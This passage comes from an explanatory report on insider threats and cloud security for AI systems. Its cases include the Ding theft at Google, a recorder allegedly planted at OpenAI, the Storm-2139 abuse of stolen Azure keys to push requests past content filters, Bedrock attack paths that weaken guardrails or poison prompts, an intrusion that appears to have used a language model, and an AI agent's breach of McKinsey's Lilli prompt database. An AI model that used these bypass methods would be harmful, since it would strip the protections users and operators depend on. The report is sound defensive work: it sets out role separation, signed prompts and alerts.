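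Ding's job was to write software for the chips that run AI programs, and Google had authorised him to read confidential documents about them. In the 2024 indictment, prosecutors alleged that he pasted material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Software that looks for known confidential files leaving the network can miss copies like these, because the new files have different names, formats and hashes.

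The indictment also describes how Google found out. In early December 2023 the company detected a later upload, which Ding had made while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material in his possession. Google did not search far enough back in its logs at that point to find the earlier uploads. Late that month it learned that he had presented himself at an event in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. Only then did it search the history of his network activity and discover the earlier uploads, about nineteen months after the first of them.

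Federal agents arrested Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of the verdict in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand for now, but Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and on four entities connected to a Chinese start-up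 investor, MiraclePlus.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". He was ruling on Ding's intent, not Google's security. But the theft still went unnoticed for a long time, and a more careful thief might be harder to detect.

Multi-party approval would not have helped when Ding opened the documents, because he opened them as part of his work, and engineers would get very little done if a colleague had to approve every page they read. Compartmentalising the documents by project could have reduced the loss, since Ding could then have copied only what his own projects needed. That might still have been a lot, because somebody who writes software for a chip has to know how the chip works.

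A limit on exports looks more promising, but its effectiveness depends on what it measures. A cap on outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights, which are often enormous files, but 2,000 pages of text can fit in an email attachment. Ding uploaded that many pages over a year, an average of eight or nine per working day. Even if he uploaded them in larger batches, an alarm for unusual volume would have had little to detect.

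Where Ding sent the files was more unusual than how much he sent. An engineer seldom has a good reason to send files from a work laptop to a personal storage account, so a company can block such transfers by default and require a second person to approve exceptions. This would have been unusually difficult for Google because Ding used Google's own cloud service. A filter that blocks outside storage companies would have let his uploads through unless it could also tell a personal account from a company one. Even if Google had blocked the uploads, Ding could have photographed his screen with a phone. No network rule would have stopped that, although it would have taken much longer and produced worse copies.

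### A recorder in a conference room at OpenAI

The third case has not gone to trial, so the engineer's conduct described here is alleged. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Abdulrahman Alfozan had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Around 28 September 2026, he allegedly plugged a recorder hidden in toilet paper into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Executives often used the room to discuss unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there.

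OpenAI found the device two days later, when a team that specialises in finding surveillance equipment swept the room, Forlini reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026). Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates. The FBI also alleges that he had used his spouse's account to ask a chatbot how to build, install and encrypt recording equipment. His questions to a "productivity tool", which Forlini takes to be internal to OpenAI, included where the company's leaders met and what was on the rooms' calendars.

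Alfozan allegedly returned on 5 October and felt behind the television for the missing recorder. At about the same time, he left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a similar device in another room at OpenAI. Forlini treats his return as a continued breakdown in security. OpenAI says that between 30 September and 9 October it suspended his network access, limited where he could go in the office and took his equipment. If the limits on his movements were already in place on 5 October, they failed. But the company was also coordinating with the FBI on when to dismiss him, and the restrictions may have come later.

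The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, the day OpenAI dismissed him. He faces up to five years in prison on a charge of intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken conversations. Prosecutors don't have to prove that he stole trade secrets or worked for a foreign state. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. As of mid-October, neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak.

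Since then the lawyers have mainly argued about bail. Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, and Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors had pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. On 24 November Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) says Alfozan was to pay half, with three old friends guaranteeing the rest.

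Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a defence motion stating that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. On 25 November, prosecutors asked for an order returning Alfozan to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives 3 December as the hearing date.

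If the allegations are true, the recorder did not use any permission Alfozan held on OpenAI's platform for AI agents, where he worked. File permissions cannot stop a person or device within earshot from picking up a conversation. Executive meetings also undo compartmentalisation. A company may store its research, its customers' plans and its government work separately, under separate permissions, but the heads of those departments then discuss all of it in the same meeting.

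In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (2026), DiMolfetta and Croxton report that researchers have called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls could have made the preparation harder. If the productivity tool had not shown an ordinary engineer where the leadership met, Alfozan would have had to find out some other way, perhaps by asking people who might remember the question. But OpenAI's rules on who could enter the room already excluded him, and if the complaint is right, they did not keep him out. xAI's review of prompts had the same weakness.

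The useful safeguards here are physical, such as admitting only people who have business in the room and searching behind the furniture. OpenAI's sweep limited the recording to about two days, which is far better than the nineteen months at Google, although two days of executive meetings could contain a great deal. Strictly applying the NSA's two-person rule, so that nobody enters alone, would also have made the device harder to plant. Few companies would accept that for a meeting room, and cleaners and technicians would need exemptions or escorts.

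### How common such cases are

There is no reliable public figure for how often employees of AI companies misuse their access. The best-known statistics cover all industries. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* attributed about a third of breaches to people inside the organisation. Most of those were mistakes, such as sending data to the wrong person, and a much smaller share were deliberate misuse.

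Even that share is only the proportion of known breaches that involved insiders, not the number of insiders per thousand who do harm in a year. The breaches are not a representative sample, because they come from organisations and investigators that contribute their cases and from cases that companies must disclose by law. Only incidents that expose data count as breaches, so the damage to ByteDance's training runs would not count.

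These cases suggest that many others stay hidden, and no count includes those that end in a quiet dismissal. A survey of Google's security staff at any time in 2022 would have missed Ding. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but did not comment publicly until October, after a report had spread on the messaging service WeChat. The public heard about the OpenAI recorder because the company called the FBI and prosecutors unsealed a complaint.

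When serious misuse is rare, a clean record is also weak evidence that a company's staff are trustworthy and its controls sufficient. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people at a company have sensitive access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously misusing it in a given year. Over five years the company should expect one case (2,000 × 5 ÷ 10,000), but there is about a 37 percent chance of having none. If the company detects only half the cases, the chance that it knows of none rises to about 61 percent.

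In the absence of counts, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) offers expert judgement. More than 20 leaders and specialists from companies, government and research ranked the areas where work on AI security matters most. They put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first, and the sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second. The paper also recommends vetting staff for access to sensitive AI capabilities. The ranking reflects what the participants think is worth doing, and they may have given weight to rare events because the damage would be severe. Some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security services. The paper discloses this conflict, and RAND, a research organisation, asked independent reviewers to consider it.

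Giving priority to sharing reports is still easy to defend. To produce a usable rate of insider misuse, a reporting system would need to include dismissals that never reach a court and the number of people at each company who had the relevant access.

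## Stolen cloud credentials on Azure OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock

The people accused at ByteDance, Google and OpenAI worked there, but other attackers are outsiders who use stolen credentials. Many of their victims rent cloud-hosted models through Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. On either service, how much control a thief has over the customer's safety policy depends mostly on which credential they stole.

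### Storm-2139 and the Azure keys

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody had stolen a customer's API key for an image generator and was using it to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. Staff revoked the key, but Microsoft says more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. The company calls the group responsible Storm-2139.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. It accused them of breaking US laws on computer fraud, copyright, trademarks and racketeering, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The filings became public on 10 January 2025. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reports that a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website the defendants relied on.

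Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), dated 27 February, names four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified a person in Illinois but dropped its civil claims against that person to avoid complicating any criminal case. It kept the right to refile them.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* alleges that "creators" in the group wrote the tools, "providers" adapted them and sold access at various prices, and "users" made the images. Microsoft said at the time that it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad.

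There is no sign that these have led to a conviction. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations with entries up to June 2026, mentions the seizure of the group's domains but no arrest or judgment. The list includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from other cases, so it would probably include any from this one.

Microsoft does not know how the group obtained all the keys. Its February announcement refers to credentials that customers had left publicly exposed, which can happen when a programmer publishes code that still contains a key. According to slides on the website of the NCSL, an association of American state legislatures, which appear to describe this case, Microsoft replaced 379 compromised keys.

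These were API keys, not administrator tokens. API keys work on Azure's data plane, where programs request text and images. Customers create resources and deploy models through the control plane, which has a separate interface. The data plane also lets users upload files and fine-tune models, so a thief might have been able to do more than generate images, but Microsoft alleges only image generation.

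The complaint describes software that passed the requests of the group's users to Azure under a customer's name, and helped them get prohibited requests past filters that were still running. This is different from changing customers' settings, which the February announcement could suggest when it states that the group "altered the capabilities" of the services.

Those filters score each prompt and each result for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, on a scale from safe to high. Any such classifier makes mistakes, and someone who can keep trying will eventually find some of them. Revoking a key stops attempts made with it, but a group with hundreds of keys can switch to another.

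Azure also looks for patterns of abuse in each customer's traffic. When Microsoft's reviewers confirm a problem, they normally email the customer and give them a chance to explain. This makes sense if the customer is responsible. If a thief is using the key, the customer may not know what the email refers to, but it could prompt them to replace the key.

A second approver would not have prevented any of this, because the insurer in our example could not have an employee approve every question its chatbot sends to a model. To protect the credential itself, Microsoft recommends replacing API keys in live services with Entra ID, its identity system, and giving each program a role with limited permissions. It advises customers who keep using keys to monitor who has access to them and regenerate them regularly, which limits how long a reseller can use a stolen key.

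The group allegedly made thousands of abusive images at other people's expense, but compartmentalisation limited the harm because a key that gave access only to the data plane could not turn off a customer's filter for everyone else.

### Eight attack paths in Bedrock

A thief with the right permission on Bedrock can do harm without tricking a filter. In March 2026 The Hacker News published a summary of eight ways to attack a company's Bedrock set-up, written by Eli Shparaga, a researcher at the security company XM Cyber. Amazon can't remove these attacks with a software update, because each starts with a permission that somebody at the company has granted and none needs a flaw in a model. Most consist of ordinary commands that an administrator might have good reason to run.

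Five of the paths mainly concern a company's data and the tools its models can use. An attacker can read the documents that a model searches, either where the company keeps them or in the database that indexes them. The attacker can also rewrite the instructions of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) or the code behind one of its tools. Another path is to add a step to a flow (a fixed sequence of operations around a model) that sends the attacker a copy of everything passing through. The same permission lets the attacker change the flow's checks on who may do what.

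The other three paths act directly on the safety policy.

The `bedrock:UpdateGuardrail` permission lets its holder lower a guardrail's filter thresholds or remove topics from its forbidden list, and `bedrock:DeleteGuardrail` lets its holder delete the guardrail. A weakened guardrail keeps its name and still blocks the worst requests, so an administrator who glances at the insurer's settings might not notice that medical advice is no longer a forbidden topic.

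Bedrock can store a company's prompts centrally, so that many applications use the same text. Anyone with the `bedrock:UpdatePrompt` permission can edit a prompt, for example by adding an instruction to ignore the rules on personal data, and the edit reaches every application that uses it. Shparaga points out that the change takes effect without anyone redeploying the application, so tools that watch for new software releases may miss it. Borg's start-up check would have the same gap here as on McKinsey's Lilli platform.

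*Conversation logs.* An attacker with permission to change Bedrock's logging configuration can send new conversations to their own store. This gives them a copy of whatever customers type, which at an insurer would include medical details. Amazon's storage services control access to existing logs through separate permissions, so someone who can delete files there can erase the evidence of past misuse without touching Bedrock. If the insurer restricts its Bedrock permissions but lets every engineer delete files from storage, its logs are still unprotected.

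XM Cyber describes all eight paths as validated, which presumably means its researchers tried them. The summary reports no criminal use of them. XM Cyber sells security products and contributed the article as a partner of The Hacker News, so it has a reason to make the list look long. But Shparaga's central claim, that "a single over-privileged identity is enough" to redirect logs or poison a prompt, is easy to accept because it follows from what the permissions do. An intrusion from a few months earlier shows how quickly an attacker can obtain such an identity.

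### The intrusion of November 2025

On 28 November 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Sysdig observed an attacker break into an unnamed company's AWS account. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstructed the attack from AWS's log of control-plane actions.

| Hours and minutes | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Took a working credential from public storage folders that held data for AI models |
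| 0:06 | Failed to take on two administrator roles, but succeeded with three other existing roles |
| 0:08 | Replaced the code of a small program that ran with administrator rights |
| 0:11 | Created a new user with full administrator rights |
| 0:58 | Began to call AI models on Bedrock, 13 times in all over the next 53 minutes |
| 1:00 | Made new keys for two existing users, one of whom had full rights over Bedrock |
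| 1:42 | Rented a GPU machine at $32.77 an hour, then shut it down after five minutes |
| 1:51 | Lost access |

The stolen credential belonged to a user without administrator rights, which the company had probably created to automate work on Bedrock. The user's rights over Bedrock itself were restricted, but it could replace the code of existing programs, one of which had administrator rights. The attacker rewrote that program to create a new key for a human administrator, ran it, and read the key in the output.

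Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether a user who cannot read a file can change the list of people who can. In this case, the company also needed to check which programs each credential could rewrite and what those programs were allowed to do. A list of the user's own permissions would not have shown that someone with the user's credentials could gain complete control in three minutes.

Least privilege would have stopped the attack at this point. The small program did not need power over the whole account, and Brucato and Clark blame its excessive rights for the escalation. They also recommend that companies limit permission to replace code to the people who deploy it. Enforced review would have worked too. If the platform had required a second person to approve new code, the attacker would have had to persuade an engineer to approve a program that makes administrator keys.

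Another recommendation is to keep numbered versions of each program and a separate pointer to the version in use. An attacker must then change the code and move the pointer. If one token can do both, this adds only one command to the attack, so the task is divided between two people only if the two steps require different credentials.

Sysdig counted 19 identities that the attacker had used by the end, made up of five users and 14 sessions under six roles. Revoking the original credential would have achieved little by then, because the attacker had made new ones and needed only one to get back in.

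Before calling any model, the attacker checked whether Bedrock was recording conversations. It was not, so they had no logging to switch off. Brucato and Clark do not report any change to a guardrail either. The attacker seems to have wanted to use expensive models and chips, perhaps to train a model or resell access, rather than to alter what the company's customers saw. Sysdig calls the theft of model access LLMjacking, a term it introduced in 2024. The financial damage in this case was probably small, since five minutes of the GPU machine costs less than three dollars. But from the eleventh minute, the attacker had the rights to follow any of XM Cyber's paths for features the company had.

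Brucato and Clark believe that the attacker relied on a language model. The attacker's code referred to a repository that does not exist, and the attacker tried account numbers that looked invented, including one made of ascending digits. This evidence is circumstantial, but the attack's speed also suggests a language model. Only three minutes passed between the first rewritten program and the new administrator. Elastic's rules for Bedrock run every five minutes, so even a perfect rule on that schedule could have raised its first alert after the attacker had full control. A requirement for a second person's approval does not depend on anyone reacting in time.

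Attackers steal programs' credentials on Azure too. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes attacks in which the intruder used compromised service principals, the identities that Azure gives to programs, to explore accounts, delete resources and obtain further credentials. A safeguard like NIST's notice of the last logon is useless for service principals, because no employee logs in as one and could spot an unfamiliar logon.

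### Who can switch a filter off

Suppose a thief steals the token of Ruth, the insurer's administrator, and wants the chatbot to produce content that its filter blocks. If the insurer uses Bedrock and Ruth manages its guardrails, the thief can delete the guardrail with one command, without Amazon's approval.

On Azure the thief would have had less power, at least as Microsoft described the service in February 2025. Customers could set the level at which each category of content was blocked. They could also have the filter run while the answer was being sent to the user, which delayed any warning. But for OpenAI's models, only customers that Microsoft had approved could fully control the filters, and turning off the storage of prompts for abuse monitoring also needed Microsoft's approval. If a customer lacked these approvals, a thief with a stolen administrator token could loosen the filters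 but not remove them.

Requiring Microsoft's approval separates duties between two companies. After stealing the insurer's credentials, the thief would still have to deceive Microsoft, and so would a dishonest insider. But Microsoft approves the customer, not each change, so once the insurer has permission, whoever holds Ruth's token has it too. The customers with the most freedom may also be the most attractive targets, because their filters can be off and their prompts unrecorded.

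Customers can also have legitimate reasons to want control. A hospital or a team that moderates violent posts may need a model to discuss material that the default filter blocks. Some customers also handle data that they are not allowed to let Microsoft's staff read. These customers all have to apply to Microsoft, wait, and depend on its judgement of what they need. Amazon's arrangement avoids this but leaves the customer's administrators unsupervised.

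A large customer can provide some supervision itself. Companies often divide their work on AWS among many accounts, grouped into an organisation under a management account. From the management account, they can set limits that apply to everyone in the accounts below. Brucato and Clark recommend a limit that allows only certain models to run, whatever permissions the caller has. In the November attack, such a limit could have blocked most of the nine models the intruder called, because the intruder controlled only one account under the organisation and had failed to get into the management account, from which the limit would be set.

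Bedrock has a similar setting for guardrails, called the organisation-enforced guardrail configuration. If the insurer controls it from the management account, someone who steals Ruth's local token can delete the chatbot's own guardrail, but the organisation's guardrail still filters the answers. The organisation's guardrail has to suit every application in the company, so it will probably be less strict than the chatbot's. The insurer could use it to block the disclosure of claim numbers everywhere and leave the rule on medical advice to the team that runs the chatbot.

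This puts the setting where fewer people can change it, but a single administrator of the management account can still remove it, which affects every application at once. The insurer should therefore require two people for changes in that account, where changes are rare, before it requires two for daily work on the chatbot.

In *Novel Bedrock Attack Techniques*, Parizer and Peleg (2026) advise companies to use Amazon's permission system to enforce specific guardrails in production. If a permission rule requires only that each request pass through some guardrail, a guardrail that blocks nothing will satisfy it.

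### Four roles for one chatbot

The insurer can split Ruth's powers into four roles. The *guardrail owner* decides what the filter blocks. The *deployer* puts new prompts and settings into service. The *application* is the chatbot, which needs a credential to call the model. The *log custodian*, a member of the security team, looks after the record of conversations. We assume that the chatbot uses a numbered version of the guardrail, so an edited guardrail has no effect until the deployer selects it. We also assume that the permission system rejects requests that don't use the insurer's guardrail.

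| Role | May do | May not do | What a thief gains from the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail owner | Write new versions of the guardrail | Put a version into service or delete one in use | Knowledge of what the filter looks for, and a weakened version that no customer meets yet |
| Deployer | Release prompts and select the guardrail version | Write guardrails or touch the logs | Control of the system prompt, and a way back to an older and perhaps weaker guardrail |
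| Application | Send questions to one approved model, through the guardrail | Change any setting or call another model | Use of the model at the insurer's expense, with the filter on |
| Log custodian | Configure, read and store the conversation logs | Change the prompt, guardrail or model | Customers' private conversations, and a way to stop or redirect the record |
| One all-powerful administrator | All of this | Nothing is out of reach | Everything in the rows above, including the means to hide it |

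With the all-powerful administrator's token, a thief could stop the logging, delete the sentence about medical advice from the prompt and remove the same topic from the guardrail, perhaps in a minute. With the four roles, the thief would need the deployer's token to change the prompt, the guardrail owner's to weaken the filter and the log custodian's to hide the changes, and an insider who held one of these tokens would need two accomplices.

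The application's token is the easiest to steal because it has to sit on a running server, but under the arrangement in the table it is also the least useful. It resembles the keys that Storm-2139 used. Whoever steals it can run up a bill and try to get past the filter, but can't remove the filter for the insurer's customers. Parizer and Peleg also recommend keeping a running program's permissions separate from those used to deploy it. Companies may be tempted to combine them because a program that can update itself is convenient.

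The deployer's token is the most dangerous of the four. The insurer could give it to an automated pipeline instead of a person. The pipeline would accept only changes that a second employee has approved in the repository, as Google does for its own programs. Somebody could still attack the pipeline, but no employee's laptop would hold a token that can rewrite the prompt.

Stealing three credentials is much harder than stealing one only if each takes separate work. The attacker in November 2025 started with one credential and ended with 19 identities, because the first one led to the power to create keys for others. If Ruth's old permission to create users survives anywhere in the account, a thief who finds it can issue tokens for all four roles. None of the four should therefore be able to create credentials, change permissions, or rewrite a program that can. The insurer needs a fifth role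 for those tasks, and should use it rarely and require a second person each time.

Tokens can also end up together by accident. Many companies send their requests through an AI gateway, a program that connects applications to models from several suppliers and holds the credentials for each. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed AI systems, including gateways built with the popular LiteLLM software, in which intruders harvested credentials. If the insurer's gateway stores only application tokens, a break-in exposes only the least powerful row of the table, but if an engineer once saved an administrator token there to fix a problem, the break-in exposes the bottom row too. Intruders can also get in through suppliers' staff, as in 2026, when outsiders used a contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview.

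Fewer than four people can fill the four roles, as long as nobody releases their own change. This arrangement protects less well against a thief than against an insider, because one stolen laptop may hold two of the tokens.

### Alerts for a weakened guardrail

The insurer will also want to know when anyone changes the filter, with or without permission. Elastic has a rule that raises an alert when anyone successfully deletes or updates a guardrail, or removes or replaces the organisation-enforced configuration.

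The rule detects that someone changed a guardrail but not whether the change weakened it, so adding a forbidden topic triggers the same alert as removing one. The investigator has to compare the old and new policies, check for an approved change request, and look for other suspicious acts by the same identity, such as a change to the logging. Elastic rates these alerts as medium severity, below its alert for disabled conversation logging. That may be sensible for a company with frequent harmless edits, but the insurer's filter should change perhaps once a month, so an unexpected edit there justifies a phone call.

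Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Security*, a set of alerts for Splunk's log-analysis software, covers the deletion of a guardrail or the logging configuration. It also covers repeated failures to list or call models, which can reveal a thief checking what the stolen credentials can access. It has no alert for updates to a guardrail, so a company that relied on it alone could miss an attacker who weakened a guardrail without deleting it.

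Neither set of alerts covers edits to managed prompts. The insurer could add an alert for them, since AWS logs prompt changes in the same place, but it would still have to judge whether a rewritten sentence was harmful.

A more direct method is to test the filter. Every few minutes, a small program could send the chatbot a question it must refuse, such as how much of a common medicine to give a child, and alert the security team if it answers. This works whether the attacker edited the guardrail, changed the prompt or swapped the model. The test detects failures only on the topics its questions cover, so the questions should vary, and the chatbot's administrators should not be able to read them in advance.

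When an alert proves real, Elastic advises restoring the approved guardrail, disabling the credential that made the change and reviewing what else its holder did. The November intrusion suggests checking straight away whether that credential was used to create others. Elastic also recommends restricting these permissions to a few administrator roles and having AWS automatically enforce the guardrail's approved state.

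### Approval features from the cloud companies

Amazon and Microsoft both offer ways to require a second person's approval, but they designed the best-known ones to protect backups from ransomware, where an intruder destroys the backups before demanding money. These features do not cover edits to a guardrail or prompt. AWS introduced multi-party approval in June 2025. It lets a team of approvers grant access to a protected backup vault when the company has lost control of the account that owns it. Azure Backup's multi-user authorisation requires a backup administrator to get permission from whoever controls a separate resource before taking steps such as disabling the protection against deletion.

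Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management comes closer. It lets a company make an administrator's role inactive by default and require a colleague to approve each activation, which lasts for a limited time. The insurer could put its rights over Azure's content filters into such a role. A thief with Ruth's password would then have to request the role, and the approver could discover the theft by calling her.

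However, the approver grants the role without approving the specific changes made with it. If Ruth asks for the role for two hours to fix a filter that wrongly blocks questions about dental claims, her colleague has good reason to agree. During those two hours, she or a thief using her session can also loosen the filter on violent content. Strict multi-party approval would show the colleague the exact edit and allow only that edit.

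According to the amended complaint, Microsoft employees who review flagged prompts from Azure OpenAI need a team manager to approve each request for access. They must use specially secured workstations and can retrieve only material that the monitoring system has flagged. Microsoft also separates the stored prompts by customer and keeps them in the customer's region. These measures protect the confidentiality of what customers write, but the complaint does not describe an equivalent rule for Microsoft employees who change the filters.

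A customer can require approval for each edit with ordinary tools. The insurer would keep the guardrail's settings and the system prompt in a repository with a protected branch, and the deployment pipeline would apply each approved change. A policy set from the management account would prevent every identity except the pipeline's from updating the guardrail or the prompt, so Ruth could not make the edit by hand in Amazon's web console. Such policies do not apply to the management account itself, so the insurer would still have to decide who can log in there and whether anyone may do so alone.

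## Writable system prompts in McKinsey's Lilli platform, 2026

On 28 February 2026, an AI agent run by the security firm CodeWall started with only a domain name, whereas the attackers on Azure and Bedrock had started with someone else's credential. Within two hours, according to CodeWall, the agent could read and write the whole production database behind Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal assistant. The database held consultants' conversations and the system prompts that specified how Lilli should answer and what it should refuse.

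### The test and McKinsey's reply

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023, and its consultants use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare client work. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the firm has more than 43,000 employees and that Lilli handles over 500,000 prompts a month.

CodeWall sells automated security testing, and its founder, Paul Price, was its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. Price told The Stack he had asked a model to pick prominent organisations with public policies on reporting security flaws, and that it selected McKinsey. The break-in cost about $20 in model usage.

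The agent exploited an SQL injection flaw in a part of the platform that required no login. Such flaws let text from a user run as a database command, and programmers have known about them since the 1990s. Price said McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed this one for more than two years.

CodeWall reported that the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. Press reports also list 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall's post lists "95 configs across 12 model types" under a heading that covers prompts and model settings, so the number of prompts may be smaller.

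CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March, McKinsey closed the unprotected routes on 2 March, and CodeWall published its post on 9 March. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), dated 11 March, says the company fixed the problem within hours. McKinsey's investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data.

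### What the public record supports

CodeWall's account and McKinsey's can both be true. Kiledjian's *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026) distinguishes between data the agent could have reached, data it opened and data it took. CodeWall mostly describes what the agent could have reached, while McKinsey's investigation looked for data that somebody had opened. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the agent had found only the names of the 728,000 files, because the firm stored the files themselves separately. If so, McKinsey had isolated its documents in a way that it had not isolated its prompts.

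CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and Kiledjian doubts the two-hour figure because this kind of extraction is usually slow. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* adds no independent evidence, since the only report it lists is CodeWall's post. However, McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability, and Price said the company's staff had read and amended the post before agreeing to a publication date. That makes it unlikely that CodeWall invented the incident, though McKinsey may have left some figures unchanged without endorsing them.

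Write access matters most here but has the least evidence. CodeWall wrote that an attacker "could have rewritten those prompts" and that it tested only enough to confirm each flaw. Nobody has reported an altered prompt, but McKinsey's statement covers client data and does not mention the prompts, and the flaw had long been open to anyone. CodeWall also claimed that a modified prompt leaves no log trail. Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because it depends on whether the company logs database changes and keeps old versions. McKinsey has not disclosed whether it did either. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) advises companies to ask after any such incident whether somebody altered the model's behaviour and whether its answers need rechecking.

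CodeWall has a commercial interest in alarming its readers. Its post ends with an invitation to prospective customers, and CodeWall later published similar reports on two other consulting firms, BCG and Bain. It is unclear whether CodeWall had permission for the test. Price considers McKinsey's disclosure policy explicit authorisation, but The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* calls it debatable whether such a policy covers reading a live database with millions of real records.

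### How a data flaw became a policy flaw

The flaw in Lilli let an outsider insert commands into the database requests of a program that stores users' searches, without having to steal an administrator token. The program used its own database credential. If CodeWall is right, that credential also had permission to change the prompts, so the database would have accepted a command to rewrite a prompt like any other request from a trusted program.

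Such an edit would have changed Lilli's instructions for tens of thousands of people without a software release or a reviewer. An attacker could have removed an instruction to refuse certain requests, slanted the financial advice, or told Lilli to include confidential details in text that consultants paste into documents for clients. Requiring two people to approve each edit in McKinsey's editing tool would not have stopped this, because the attacker's command would have gone straight to the database.

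D'Angelo argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the way in was an ordinary software flaw and that the AI system only increased the possible damage. Any large platform will have such flaws from time to time, so it makes sense to ask what else someone exploiting a flaw in the chat software should be able to reach.

The simplest improvement would have been to leave the prompts in their database table and let the chat software read that table but not write to it. McKinsey could have done this because common database systems let an administrator set permissions for each table. The injected command to change a prompt would then have failed. Read-only access would not stop someone who stole the database administrator's credential, because that person could edit every table and change the permissions.

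CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, published in April 2026, describes a similar mix of assets. According to CodeWall, one program's account could read and write 11 databases. The agent could read the database holding the platform's activity log, which contained 36,869 login tokens, each valid for a year. An intruder who read the log could therefore have impersonated the employees whose tokens it contained.

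### A design that keeps policy apart from data

A stronger design for Lilli would move the prompts out of the database and let the serving system detect any change made outside the approved route.

1. McKinsey keeps each prompt as a file in a repository that numbers every version, and a colleague reviews each change, as in the design discussed for Grok. Staff can see who changed a sentence and restore the old one.
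2. After approval, a signing service attaches a digital signature. It computes the signature with a private key that no other system holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes a single character, the check fails. The signature should also cover the assistant's name and the version number, because otherwise an attacker could substitute a genuine prompt from another assistant or an old, weaker one.
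3. A release program copies the signed file to a separate prompt store. Only this program's identity can write there, and it has no access to conversations or user accounts.
4. The serving system, which answers the consultants, has read-only access to the prompt store. It holds the public key, so it can check signatures but not create them.
5. Each time the serving system loads a prompt, it checks the signature and confirms that this is the version it should be using. If either check fails, it rejects the file and continues with the last prompt that passed.
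6. The failure sends an alert to the security team, which finds out who or what changed the file.

With this design, the SQL injection would still have exposed the chat messages, but nobody could have used it to change Lilli's instructions. The design also fits ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard that requires organisations to authenticate and version-control their AI assets. The standard recommends, but does not require, a log of changes to system prompts and the ability to restore a known good state.

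*Prompt Fencing* (2025) proposes a security gateway that checks signatures before any text reaches the model, rejects prompts whose signatures are missing or invalid, and logs these events. It makes sense to do this check in ordinary software because a language model can't reliably verify a signature by reading it. The proposed gateway also manages the keys, but for Lilli it would be safer to keep the private key elsewhere, since an intruder who controlled the gateway could otherwise sign new prompts.

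*BadEngram* (2026), a paper on hidden attacks on language models' memory components, includes a similar check for model files. The producer signs a list of approved files with a hash for each, and the check fails if any file is missing, extra or altered. In a test on a full production model, it accepted the original and identified the six components the attack had changed.

### Why testing the answers is not enough

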